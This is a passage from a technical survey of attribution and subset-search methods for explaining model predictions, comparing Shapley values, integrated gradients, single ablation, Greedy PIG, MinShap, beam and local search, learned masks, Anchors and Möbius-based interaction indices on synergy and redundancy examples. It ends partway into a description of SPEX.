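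*Integrated gradients* works only for models that have gradients. In a linear model, an input's contribution is its coefficient times its value, and The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) looks for an equivalent in deep networks. The gradient could take the place of the coefficient, but it fails where the output has levelled off. If f(x) = min(x, 1) and x = 2, the gradient is 0, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

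IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Programs approximate the integral by computing the gradient at many points on the line. One backward pass computes the gradient at a point for every input, so the number of passes need not grow with n.

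### The four pairs again

For two elements, an element's single-ablation score is the loss given earlier for the additive, AND, OR and exclusive-or pairs. Its Shapley value is the average of its loss and its gain.

| Pair | Single ablation, each element | Shapley value, each element | Smallest set with the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | {A, B} |
| AND | 1 | 0.5 | {A, B} |
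| OR | 0 | 0.5 | {A} or {B} |
| Exclusive-or, random replacement | 0.5 | 0.25 | {A, B} |

Single ablation distinguishes the additive, AND and OR pairs, which the Shapley value cannot do, but it gives both arms of the OR a score of 0 even though the model needs one of them. A search for a single smallest set reports only one arm of the OR, and it returns {A, B} for the other three pairs, whether or not the two effects are additive.

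Single ablation and the Shapley value together distinguish all four pairs. For two elements, the single-ablation effect minus the Shapley value is half the interaction, which gives 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.25 in the order of the table. With more elements, this difference combines many interactions. *Influence decompositions for neural network attribution* makes the related point that methods that change inputs only one at a time or in small groups leave important properties of the model hidden.

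Integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley value on these pairs if the score changes at a constant rate as one element goes from absent to fully present and the other stays fixed. For an AND pair with output xy, for example, the gradient with respect to x is y, which averages 0.5 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

The methods can also give different results for the same function. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) discusses min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 and gives x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because neither raises the output without the other. Single ablation gives each a score of 1, and the smallest sufficient set contains both.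 The original paper on integrated gradients used this example and called the choice between its answer and the Shapley value subjective.

The paper that introduced SHAP appealed to intuition instead. Participants in its study were told a story about three workers who scored 5, 4 and 0 and shared a payment equal to the highest score any of them achieved. All the participants divided the payment into 3, 2 and 0, as the Shapley value does. Camburu and colleagues point out that the paper does not give the number of participants or their instructions. Single ablation would give the workers 1, 0 and 0, and the smallest sufficient set contains only the first worker.

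### Different questions about the same prediction

Camburu and colleagues argue that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets describe different things, and that both can be correct. A Shapley value is an element's average effect across many reduced versions of the input, while a minimal sufficient set contains just enough elements to produce the particular prediction being explained.

The difference between Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets can be shown with simple rules in place of trained models, so that the correct explanation is not in doubt. One rule rates a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9. Its only minimal sufficient set is {very, good}, but the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and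 0.116 for "very". "Nice" scores about three times as high as "very" because it adds 0.7 to the rating whenever "good" is missing, although removing it from the full review does not change the rating.

The other examples use rules that rate one aspect of a beer or the beer overall. Each opinion word has a fixed value and counts towards the nearest aspect word, such as "smell".

| Review | Rating | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient sets |
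|---|---|---|---|
| "Tastes good, refreshing." | Taste | Tastes 0.4, good 0.1, refreshing 0.1 | {Tastes, good}, {Tastes, refreshing} |
| "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." | Taste | Tastes 0.58, first "amazing" 0.42, second "amazing" 0.08, smell −0.08 | {Tastes, first "amazing"}, {Tastes, second "amazing"} |
| "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." | Smell | smell −0.29, Tastes 0.26, horrible −0.14, peculiar −0.13 | {peculiar, smell} |
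| "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." | Overall | amazing 0.52, good 0.40, bad −0.23, smell 0.15, appearance 0.12, taste 0.03 | {amazing, appearance} |

For "Tastes good, refreshing", the minimal sets show that "Tastes" with either opinion word is enough. The two opinion words have equal Shapley values, but these values do not show whether the rule requires one or both. Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) can return only one of the two sets, because it returns sets that do not overlap and both contain "Tastes".

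The Shapley values are more informative for the review that uses "amazing" twice. The second "amazing" describes the smell, and it counts towards taste only when the search has removed both "smell" and the first "amazing". One of the two minimal sets therefore results from the removal process, not from how the rule applies to the full review. The low Shapley value of the second "amazing" hints at this.

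In the third review, the minimal set is correct, but removing words distorts the Shapley values. Without "Tastes", "horrible" describes the smell, so "Tastes" gets a score twice the size of that for "peculiar", the word that determines the rating.

Neither method explains the last review well. The good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly, so the minimal set leaves both out. The Shapley values include them but do not show the cancellation, and they make "taste" look much less important than "smell" even though the rule treats all aspects equally. Camburu and colleagues suggest using both methods, because the minimal set shows that the appearance is enough and the Shapley values show that the rule used the other words too. They left future studies to test whether people benefit from seeing both.

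### Building sets from attribution scores

In the SIS paper, Carter and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can replace the search. They ranked the words of each beer review by integrated gradients, by single ablation and by LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. They then made two kinds of set from each ranking.

One kind of set contained as many top-ranked words as SIS had used for the same review, and the predictions from these sets often fell far below the threshold of 0.85. The other kind was built by adding words in ranked order until the score reached the threshold, so every set was sufficient. The table gives the median and maximum length of these sets as a share of the review, for networks that predict three different ratings.

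| Source of the ranking | Aroma: median, longest | Appearance: median, longest | Palate: median, longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9%, 17.3% | 2.6%, 10.6% | 2.4%, 13.7% |
| Single ablation | 5.1%, 18.3% | 3.0%, 14.9% | 2.8%, 11.8% |
| LIME | 7.2%, 84.0% | 3.7%, 98.2% | 3.0%, 57.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7%, 89.7% | 3.7%, 89.3% | 3.2%, 56.1% |

The very long sets may be partly due to how Carter and colleagues prepared the rankings. For integrated gradients, they summed the absolute values of the scores within each word's vector. A word that counted strongly against a good rating could therefore rank near the top and lower the predicted rating when they added it to the set. LIME deleted words from the review, while the sufficiency test replaced them with an average vector.

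Single ablation is the fairest comparison because it used the same replacement as SIS and kept the signs of the scores. Its median set length was 15 to 31 per cent greater than that of SIS. For a 200-word review, single ablation ranks the words with 201 model calls, while SIS needs about 20,000. Single ablation may therefore be good enough when computation is limited and a slightly larger set is acceptable.

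In the aroma sets, removing one word from the full review caused a median loss of 0.011 for words chosen by SIS and 0.021 for words chosen by the single-ablation ranking. SIS needed fewer words even though each had less effect by itself, which is consistent with the top-ranked words partly duplicating each other.

Carter and colleagues also treated the attribution scores as additive. For the DNA networks, they added bases until the integrated-gradient scores summed to the rise in output needed to reach the threshold, but the networks' output on these sets was often still below it. The scores for the whole input sum to the change in output it produces, but the scores for a subset do not have to sum to the change that subset produces alone.

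### Combining scores with a search

The simplest hybrid computes scores once, then adds elements from the highest score down until the prediction holds. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) combined SHAP scores with a greedy search for the smallest set of features that determines a prediction. They tested three types of classifier on data about incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer, and found that most predictions were determined by only some of the features. They describe these predictions as depending on interactions among a few features, but a small sufficient set is not evidence of an interaction, because the effects of its elements may simply add up.

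This approach still guarantees a sufficient set and adds at most n calls to those needed for the scores, but the set may not be minimal. In the film review, the Shapley order is "good", "nice", "very", and the rating rises from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.9 as the words are added. The search keeps all three words, although "very" and "good" are enough. A final pass that tries to drop each word would remove "nice". Redundant elements make this problem worse, since several copies of one strong element can all rank above a different element that is still needed.

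*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by recomputing the scores. It runs integrated gradients, fixes the highest-scoring elements at their original values, and reruns the method on the rest.

The second round distinguishes synergy from redundancy. For an AND pair with output xy, A and B both score 0.5 in the first round. Once A is fixed at 1, the gradient for B is 1 along the whole line, so B scores 1. For an OR pair with output x + y − xy, both elements also score 0.5 in the first round, but B scores 0 once A is fixed at 1. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in output, which is 1 in both cases. They total 1.5 for AND and 0.5 for OR.

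The method can also detect an AND pair in its first round, when ordinary forward selection sees no gain, because the line raises both inputs together. Axiotis and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between an element's integrated-gradients score and its gain when added alone. With a baseline of zero kept elements, the limit is half the largest possible size of

Σ_(j ≠ i) ∂²g/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ,

where g is the score and sᵢ runs from 0 (element i removed) to 1 (kept). These mixed derivatives are zero when there are no interactions. In the AND and OR pairs the limit is 0.5, which is exactly the difference between the score of 0.5 and a gain of 0 or 1. A cheaper version of Greedy PIG uses one gradient per round, taken at the current set. It performed almost as well in a test on advertising data, but it would miss the AND pair, because the gradient of xy is zero when both inputs are zero.

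Axiotis and colleagues tested the full Greedy PIG method on 1,466 ImageNet images. They kept the top-ranked colour values and plotted the probability of the predicted class against the number kept. The area under the median curve was 0.85 for Greedy PIG, 0.26 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.44 for the best of three other variants. Greedy PIG (100 rounds of 20 gradients) and integrated gradients both used 2,000 gradients, so its improvement over integrated gradients did not come from extra computation.

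The test favours Greedy PIG, because the method chooses elements to raise this same probability and may benefit from the network's odd responses to heavily masked images. In a less direct test, Axiotis and colleagues arranged four images in a grid and checked whether most of the 15,000 top-ranked values for a class lay in the image of that class. This was true in 83 per cent of cases for Greedy PIG and 66 per cent for integrated gradients, but the test used only 25 grids.

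Once Greedy PIG has selected one of several redundant elements, the others score 0. Axiotis and colleagues intend this and note that their formulation does not suit users who want redundant elements to score equally.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the Shapley value's average of an element's gains over all orders with the smallest gain, and keeps the element only if this minimum is above zero. In the paper's example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known, but their Shapley values are 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for X₃. The smallest gains are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X₃.

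MinShap assumes *null monotonicity*, which means that if adding an element to a set changes nothing, adding it to any larger set changes nothing either. Under this condition, an element's smallest gain is zero exactly when ablating it alone has zero effect. With exact scores, MinShap would therefore keep the same elements as single ablation. It has an advantage when researchers have to estimate the scores from data, because it then keeps an element only if adding it produces a gain in every sampled order.

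In four simulated problems, Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with LOCO, a form of single ablation that retrains the model with one feature left out at a time. They measured how similar the selected features were from one simulated dataset to the next, where 1 means identical. MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and LOCO between 0.67 and 0.74. Repeating LOCO on many random halves of the data raised its scores to between 0.72 and 1.00 but took much longer. LOCO was more accurate than MinShap when there was little data. With a random forest on California house prices, MinShap usually kept only income and location, with a prediction error of 0.346. LOCO kept seven of the eight features and had an error of 0.320, so some of the features MinShap dropped were useful.

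Interactions can violate the condition. In the AND pair, A adds nothing alone but adds 1 after B, so its minimum is 0. The same is true of B, so MinShap drops both elements. It also drops both elements of an exclusive-or pair. The OR pair satisfies the condition, but each element is redundant given the other, so MinShap drops both and leaves an insufficient set. In the film review, all three words have a minimum of 0, including the two that produce the rating.

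Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying MinShap to sparse autoencoder features, attention heads and circuits, but have not tested this. They expect the condition to hold approximately where components work independently, and to fail where components interact strongly or change their behaviour after an ablation.

### The methods compared

The last two columns of the table describe the AND and OR pairs.

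| Method | Question answered | Cost | Synergy (AND) | Redundancy (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | How much does the intact model lose without this element? | n + 1 calls | Each element scores the full 1 | Both score 0 |
| Shapley value | How much does this element add on average, over all orders? | 2ⁿ calls, or about n per sampled order | Both score 0.5 | Both score 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | How much does this input contribute along the line from the baseline? | One gradient per point on the line | Both score 0.5 if the output is xy | Both score 0.5 if the output is x + y − xy |
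| Minimal set by backward elimination | Which few elements are enough? | n(n + 1)/2 calls for one full run | Keeps both | Keeps one and does not show the alternative |
| Adding elements by SHAP score | Are the top-scoring elements enough? | The cost of the scores plus up to n calls | Keeps both | Keeps one, but may add copies before other elements that the set needs |
| Greedy PIG | Which elements contribute most, given those already chosen? | Rounds × gradients per round | Scores 0.5, then 1 | Scores 0.5, then 0 |
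| MinShap | Does this element add something in every order? | About n calls per sampled order, or n trained models | Drops both | Drops both |

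## Searches that change several elements at once

Greedy search misses an AND pair because it selects one element before testing two together. Other searches test several changes at once. They keep more than one candidate set, sample sets at random, adjust every element simultaneously with gradients, or look for rules that hold across many altered inputs.

### Trying pairs and keeping more candidates

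The most direct remedy is to try every pair. The earlier model has an AND pair, A and B, and 50 other elements that each add 0.001. A search over pairs finds {A, B} in its first step, because that pair scores 1 and no other pair scores more than 0.002. This step takes 1,326 calls, compared with 52 for testing single elements.

The number of model calls rises quickly with the number of elements. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs, and a full run that adds two words at a time takes 671,650 calls, about 33 times as many as ordinary forward selection. The search would still miss three-way parity, where no pair shows a signal.

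Looking ahead also helps when removing elements. In the six-component network from Hadad and colleagues, a search that tests removing two components at a time can drop each cancelling pair and leave only c₁.

*Beam search* is a compromise that needs less computation. At each step it keeps the best L sets instead of one, tries adding each remaining element to each set, and keeps the best L results. In the medical example, a beam of width two keeps test A and one of the other two tests, so it finds the best pair, B and C. But a beam of width five fails on the AND pair above, because weak elements take all five places. The beam needs a width of 51 to be sure of keeping A or B after the first step, and at that width it tests all 1,326 pairs.

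Leysen and colleagues tried a beam search of width five on their recommender data. With a target of 98 per cent of the original quality, it kept 2.8 to 6.6 percentage points less of the users' histories than forward selection did, but needed about four times as many model calls. With the EASE model, it still did worse than backward elimination, so changing the direction of the search helped more than widening it. On Netflix, for example, the beam search kept 71.5 per cent of the history, while backward elimination kept 49.3 per cent and needed only about a fifth as many calls.

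A search can also treat pairs as the elements. In *CIDR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a small set of word pairs whose removal changes a sentiment prediction, so their sets are necessary, not sufficient. They score each pair by adding the two words' integrated gradients to a fraction β of the scores each word gets when the other is missing. They use these scores to choose which pairs to leave out by solving a knapsack problem (packing as many items as possible under a weight limit). They solve it ten times with random variations and keep the pairs that recur.

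However, the pair score does not measure synergy, because adding its two parts favours redundant words. With β = 0.5, an AND pair with output xy scores 1, an additive pair with the same total effect scores 1.5, and an OR pair scores 2. Comparing the two parts would distinguish these cases.

### Best-first search

Beam search permanently discards every set outside the current best few, whereas *best-first search* keeps them so that it can return to one if it stalls. At each step, it takes the highest-scoring set that it has not yet extended and scores every set that differs from that one by a single element.

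Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, compared best-first search with hill-climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring set and stops when no single change improves the score. They were choosing features for training, and scored each set by the estimated accuracy of models trained on it. Both searches started with no features. Best-first search stopped after five extensions in a row failed to improve the result.

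The table gives test accuracy for ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees. The last column is for a best-first search that started with all the features.

| Data | All features | Hill-climbing | Best-first, forward | Best-first, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corral | 100% | 75.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Monk1 | 82.41% | 75.00% | 97.22% | 97.22% |
| Monk2-local | 82.41% | 67.13% | 95.60% | 95.60% |
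| Three of seven | 91.60% | 77.34% | 77.34% | 100% |
| Average of eight real datasets | 84.53% | 86.67% | 86.64% | 85.35% |

The first four datasets are artificial and contain strong interactions. In Corral, the label is (A₀ AND A₁) OR (B₀ AND B₁), but another feature matches the label 75 per cent of the time. Hill-climbing chose that feature, then stopped because adding any other single feature did not help. Best-first search continued and found the four features that define the label.

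In "three of seven" (called m-of-n-3-7-10 in the paper), the label is positive when at least three of seven features are 1, and three other features are irrelevant. If two of the seven are known to be 0, the chance of a positive label is still 50 per cent, so no pair of features improves on always guessing "positive". Three zeros lower the chance to 31 per cent, so the best guess becomes "negative". Forward best-first search stopped before trying any set of three. When Kohavi and John allowed 29 extensions without improvement, it found the right seven features after scoring 193 of the 1,024 possible sets.

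On the real datasets, best-first search was no more accurate than hill-climbing. Starting from all the features did not help ID3 there either. Interactions that cannot be detected from any single feature may therefore have been rare or unimportant in those datasets.

Kohavi and John made the backward search practical by combining changes. After scoring each change to a set separately, they tried the best two together, then the best three, and so on while the estimated accuracy kept rising. This saves steps, but the method chooses which changes to combine by their separate scores, so in a forward search it can miss an AND pair, just as forward selection does.

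### Local search from random starts

*Local search* starts from a complete candidate set and improves it by small changes. Hase and colleagues introduced a version called Parallel Local Search for finding the words behind a text classifier's prediction:

1. Fix the number of words to keep, and draw ten random sets of that size.
2. For each set, propose a neighbouring set that the search has not yet tried.
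3. Move to the new set only if it scores better.
4. Repeat until the model calls run out, and return the best set found.

Because the set's size is fixed, each move swaps words in and out. Random starts help with an AND pair because one member may already be in the set, and a single swap can then bring in the other. If each set keeps 20 per cent of the words, a random start contains at least one member of the pair about 36 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten starts does so about 99 per cent of the time.

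Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the model. They measured how far the model's confidence fell when only the chosen words remained, averaged over sets that kept 5 to 50 per cent of the text. On SNLI, with models trained on masked inputs, confidence fell by 14.2 points for local search, 27.1 for LIME and 32.9 for integrated gradients. When they removed the chosen words instead, local search lowered confidence by up to 20.8 points more than LIME did.

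Much of this advantage comes from testing whole sets. Drawing random sets and keeping the best one gave a fall of 15.4 points on SNLI and beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons on this measure. Local search was the only method that consistently beat random sampling, by up to 7.6 points for kept words and 17 points for removed words. The comparison left out ordinary forward selection and backward elimination, so it does not show whether local search improves on them.

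### Random subsets

Besides supplying candidates, random sets can show which elements matter. If a search keeps each element independently with probability q, a given pair appears together in a fraction q² of the sets, and a given triple in q³. Seeing a given pair together 50 times takes about 200 sets if q is 0.5, 3,500 if q is 0.12 and 500,000 if q is 0.01.

Comparing the average scores of random sets with and without A can reveal its effect without a separate test of every pair. Suppose each set includes B with probability q. In the AND model, A adds 1 only when B is present, so sets with A score q higher on average than sets without it. In the OR model, A adds 1 only when B is absent, so the average difference is 1 − q. With q = 0.5, both differences are 0.5, even though adding A first in forward selection gives no gain in the AND model and ablating A alone causes no loss in the OR model.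 A higher q makes synergy easier to detect but redundancy harder.

The same averaging works for the parity of three bits among 1,000. If replaced bits are set by coin tosses, keeping one of the three raises the chance of the original output by 0.5q² on average, or 0.125 when q is 0.5. About 1,600 model runs would usually be enough to rank the three bits at the top, whereas testing directly would involve 166 million possible triples. But the ranking does not show that the three bits work as a group, and when q is 0.5, the average increase halves with every bit added to the parity.

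Sampling can become more efficient if it concentrates on promising elements. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, do this with a method called LAMPS. It finds which features in a dataset help to predict an outcome by training many models, so it does not explain one fixed model. It works as follows:

1. Give every feature the same small sampling probability, such as 0.12.
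2. Train thousands of models, each on a random sample of the observations and features.
3. For each feature, compare the average prediction of the models that lack it with the average of all the models, using observations that those models did not see in training. The increase in error is the feature's importance.
4. Raise the sampling probability of important features, up to a cap of 0.8, and lower the others to keep the expected number of features per model the same.
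5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few rounds, then select the features whose probability is above half the cap.

Liu and Zheng choose the number of models so that each pair of features appears together often enough. With their settings, each round needs 5,788 models, about twice as many as single features would require.

They also prove that LAMPS can find two features, u and v, that affect the outcome only through their interaction. Let ‖f_uv‖² be the variance that the interaction contributes to the outcome, q_u and q_v the current sampling probabilities, and ε the error in either feature's estimated importance. One of the conditions is

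‖f_uv‖² > 72ε / (41 q_u q_v).

When both probabilities are 0.12, the interaction must be at least 122 times as large as the error, compared with 50 times for the effect of a feature that acts alone. The first round is the hardest because the two features rarely appear together. If LAMPS detects them, it samples both more often, which strengthens their signal in the next round. When both probabilities reach the cap of 0.8, the interaction needs to be only 2.7 times as large as the error. The proof also limits the total error over irrelevant features, and assumes that the features are independent and that only one interacting pair exists.

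### Removing many attention heads at once

Random removal has also found attention heads that single-head ablation missed. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied ten models that answer questions about images. The researchers prompted each model to name the main object in a picture, and looked for heads that carry information from the image to the text. They removed a head's contribution by replacing the image information available to it with an average.

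Removing one attention head at a time had little effect. In 80 per cent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the difference in the answer's score. Kim and colleagues suspected that other heads were compensating for the missing one. They therefore removed many heads at once, repeated this with different groups, and fitted a linear model that predicts the score from which heads are intact. Each coefficient estimates a head's average contribution when many other heads are missing.

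For all ten models, the linear model explained more than 77 per cent of the variation in the score on average. Kim and colleagues then restored the heads in order of their coefficients. Recovering 80 per cent of the score took fewer heads in this order than in an order based on ablating each head on its own or on how strongly each head attends to the image.

Lowering the score below 20 per cent by removing the top-ranked heads from the intact model took many more heads than recovering 80 per cent of it had, and the gap was wider in larger models. Redundancy would produce this pattern, since a small group of heads is enough to recover most of the score, but other heads can replace that group when it is removed. The linear model cannot show which heads replace which, because it has no terms for pairs of heads.

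### Randomised greedy search

Randomness can also help a greedy search avoid a bad first choice. In the medical example, if forward selection considers only two randomly chosen tests at each step, test A, its usual first choice, is unavailable at the first step a third of the time. The search then picks B or C, followed by the other, which gives the best pair. Ten runs have about a 98 per cent chance of finding that pair at least once.

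In *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025) analysed a method that restricts each step in this way but averages the predictions from all the runs instead of keeping the best one. They proved that, under certain conditions, averaging reduces prediction error compared with ordinary forward selection. Their main results assume a linear regression with uncorrelated features, where forward selection already finds the best set of every size. The improvement in that case comes from smoothing the choice between features of similar strength, so it is not evidence that the method finds interactions. They describe the evidence that random choices help greedy search avoid mistakes as largely empirical.

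### Learned masks

A *learned mask* changes all the elements together. Give each element a mask value mᵢ, which is 1 if the element stays and 0 if its replacement takes over. The aim is to find the mask that minimises

D(f(x), f(x_m)) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ,

where x_m is the masked input, D is the distance between the original and masked outputs, and λ is the penalty for each element kept. A larger λ gives a smaller set but allows a larger change in the output.

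The search then takes three steps:

1. Let each mᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, so that an element can be a mixture of its original value and its replacement.
2. Adjust all the mask values by gradient descent. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every element.
3. Round the values to 0 or 1, and run the model on the resulting set to check that it is sufficient.

Gradients can detect joint effects because the other elements are partly present. For an AND pair with output m_A m_B, the objective is the distance 1 − m_A m_B plus the penalty λ(m_A + m_B). Increasing m_A reduces the distance at rate m_B and raises the penalty at rate λ, so gradient descent raises m_A whenever m_B is greater than λ. If λ is 0.1 and both values start at 0.5, both rise to 1.

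However, the result depends on the starting values. If both start at 0.05, they fall to 0 and the search misses the pair. Larger groups are harder to find. For an AND of five elements that all start at 0.5, the gradient for each depends on the product of the other four values, which is 0.0625. With λ = 0.1, all five fall to 0, even though keeping them all would lower the objective from 1 to 0.5.

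Rounding can also fail, as it does in the network from Hadad and colleagues that outputs its first hidden unit minus its second plus its third, where each unit passes on the same number. Suppose that number is 1, D is the squared difference, λ is 0.1 and every mask value starts at 1. Gradient descent correctly removes the second unit but leaves the mask values of the other two at 0.475 each. The output is then 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. Rounding both values down gives 0 and rounding both up gives 2, although keeping either unit alone would give exactly 1.

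One solution is to treat each mask value as a probability and draw masks of zeros and ones during training, so that the objective measures the sets the model will run on. In the three-unit network, keeping each of the two remaining units half the time gives an output of 0 or 2 in half the draws, and the distance penalises these outputs. Any small difference between the two probabilities then grows until the search keeps one unit and drops the other. Drawing masks also avoids half-present words, which a model may respond to arbitrarily.

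Hase and colleagues tested a learned mask of this kind, adapted from a method by Fong and Vedaldi. They used Gumbel-Softmax, which approximates random draws with a smooth function so that gradients can pass through them. With about 1,000 passes, the learned mask did worse than random sampling on all five datasets in their main comparison. On SNLI, for models trained on masked inputs, confidence fell by 34.0 points with the learned mask and 15.4 with random sampling. They tested one implementation with a small compute budget, on texts with few elements. Researchers also learn masks over thousands of circuit edges, where random sampling has little chance of finding a good set.

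### Rules that hold across many inputs

The searches described so far mostly judge a set by a single replacement or an average score. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead looks for rules under which the model's prediction stays the same across many altered inputs. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that "not" and "bad" are both present. The prediction should nearly always stay positive when the other words change.

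A rule's *precision* is the probability that the prediction stays the same when its conditions hold and the rest of the input varies:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from the altered inputs that satisfy rule A.

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95, so this is a form of probabilistic sufficiency. For text, they replace the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words similar to the originals. Among rules that are precise enough, they prefer the one with the greatest *coverage*, the share of all altered inputs to which the rule applies. Shorter rules usually have greater coverage.

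The basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest precision. The precision is unknown, so the search has to estimate it from samples. Testing every candidate equally would waste model calls on rules that are clearly worse. The search therefore uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several uncertain options:

1. Keep an upper and a lower confidence bound on each rule's precision.
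2. Sample again from the rule with the highest estimate and from the rival with the highest upper bound.
3. Stop when the leader's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound, give or take a tolerance ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. The search then draws more samples until the rule's precision can be confidently placed above or below 0.95. As a rough guide to the sample size, it takes 59 matching predictions in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a single rule's precision is at least 0.95.

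Like forward selection, a search that adds conditions one at a time can miss an exclusive-or pair. Ribeiro and colleagues extend the method to keep several candidate rules, which Hase and colleagues describe as a beam search. Keeping several rules helps only if one of them contains a member of the pair.

The rules can reveal surprising behaviour. For one photograph, a model that answers questions about images answered "dog" to almost any question containing "What", including "What floor is featured in this picture?". In tests by Hase and colleagues, Anchors preserved the model's confidence less well than random sampling, with a fall of 31.0 points on SNLI. But Anchors searches for rules that apply to many similar inputs, not for the set that gives the highest confidence on one masked text.

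The Alan Turing Institute notes that the sampling takes a lot of computation, especially with many features, and that the method has to divide continuous values such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It also notes that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high.

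## Measuring interactions directly

The searches described so far can find elements that work together without showing that they interact. For example, a learned mask may keep both members of an AND pair, but the mask would look the same if the two acted independently. The alternative is to estimate the interactions and use them to predict the score of any subset.

### From pairs to larger groups

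The pairwise interaction I(A, B) is the joint gain of two elements minus their separate gains. The *Möbius transform* extends this subtraction to groups of any size. The Möbius term of a group T is the part of its score that the smaller groups inside it do not account for:

m(T) = Σ_(S ⊆ T) (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S).

For one element this is the gain v(A) − v(∅), and for two it is I(A, B). For three it is

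m(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅).

The score of any set S is the sum of the terms of all the groups inside it, including the empty one.

In the earlier example of three-bit parity, with coin tosses replacing the removed bits, the score is 0.5 until all three bits are in the set, and then 1. Each single term is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and each pair term is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The triple term is 1 − 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it accounts for the whole rise in the score.

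A third-order term can be positive without synergy. The three medical tests detect 15, 13 and 13 per cent of patients separately, and their detections only overlap. The pair terms are −10, −10 and −7, and the triple term is +6, which brings the total to the correct 20 per cent. The triple term is positive because 6 per cent of patients test positive on all three tests. The single terms count these patients three times and the pair terms subtract them three times, so the triple term has to add them back.

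Redundancy can also require very many terms. If any one of ten interchangeable elements is enough for a score of 1, each of the 1,023 non-empty groups has a term of 1 or −1. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for an alternative OR transform, which describes this function with a single term.

### What the interaction indices do with higher orders

A full list of Möbius terms is too long to read, so researchers usually report interactions only up to a maximum order, often pairs. Three common indices handle the higher-order terms differently:

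- The *Shapley interaction index* averages the pairwise difference over all sets of other elements, with equal weight for each set size. A pair receives its own Möbius term, half the term of every triple that contains it, a third of every four-way term, and so on.
- The *Shapley-Taylor index* keeps the Möbius terms below the maximum order. It divides each term above that order equally among the groups of the maximum size inside it.
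- *Faith-SHAP* chooses values whose sums predict v(S) as closely as possible in a weighted fit over all subsets, while matching the scores of the empty and full sets exactly.

The table applies them to three-way parity, where the score rises by 0.5 in total.

| Index | Maximum order | Each element | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 0.167 | 0.25 | – |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 0.167 | – |
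| Faith-SHAP | 2 | −0.083 | 0.25 | – |
| Shapley interaction | 3 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-SHAP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a maximum order of two, all three indices spread the third-order effect over pairs that have no effect of their own. The Shapley interaction index would give the same pair values if each pair added 0.25 and there were no third-order effect. Its values don't add up to the rise in the score. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP values do, but Faith-SHAP gives each bit a negative value only to offset the pair values. Its fit predicts a score of 0.417 with one bit and 0.583 with two, but the true score is 0.5 in both cases.

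Computing the interaction indices exactly requires scoring every subset. Butler and colleagues left the indices out of their experiments, which had up to 512 elements per input, because the available programs list every possible interaction.

### Finding the large interactions from a sample

A text of 100 words contains 75 million groups of five words. If only a few groups matter, a method can find them without testing every group. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few non-zero terms, the number of measurements needed grows with the number of those terms but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A text of n words has roughly nᵈ candidate groups of up to d words, and the logarithm of nᵈ is d log n. Moving from single words to groups of up to five therefore multiplies the estimated number of measurements by about five. Butler and colleagues use this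 estimate as a rough guide, since the theory does not apply directly to their method.

*SPEX*, an earlier method from an overlapping team, uses the Fourier transform of the value function:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) v(S).

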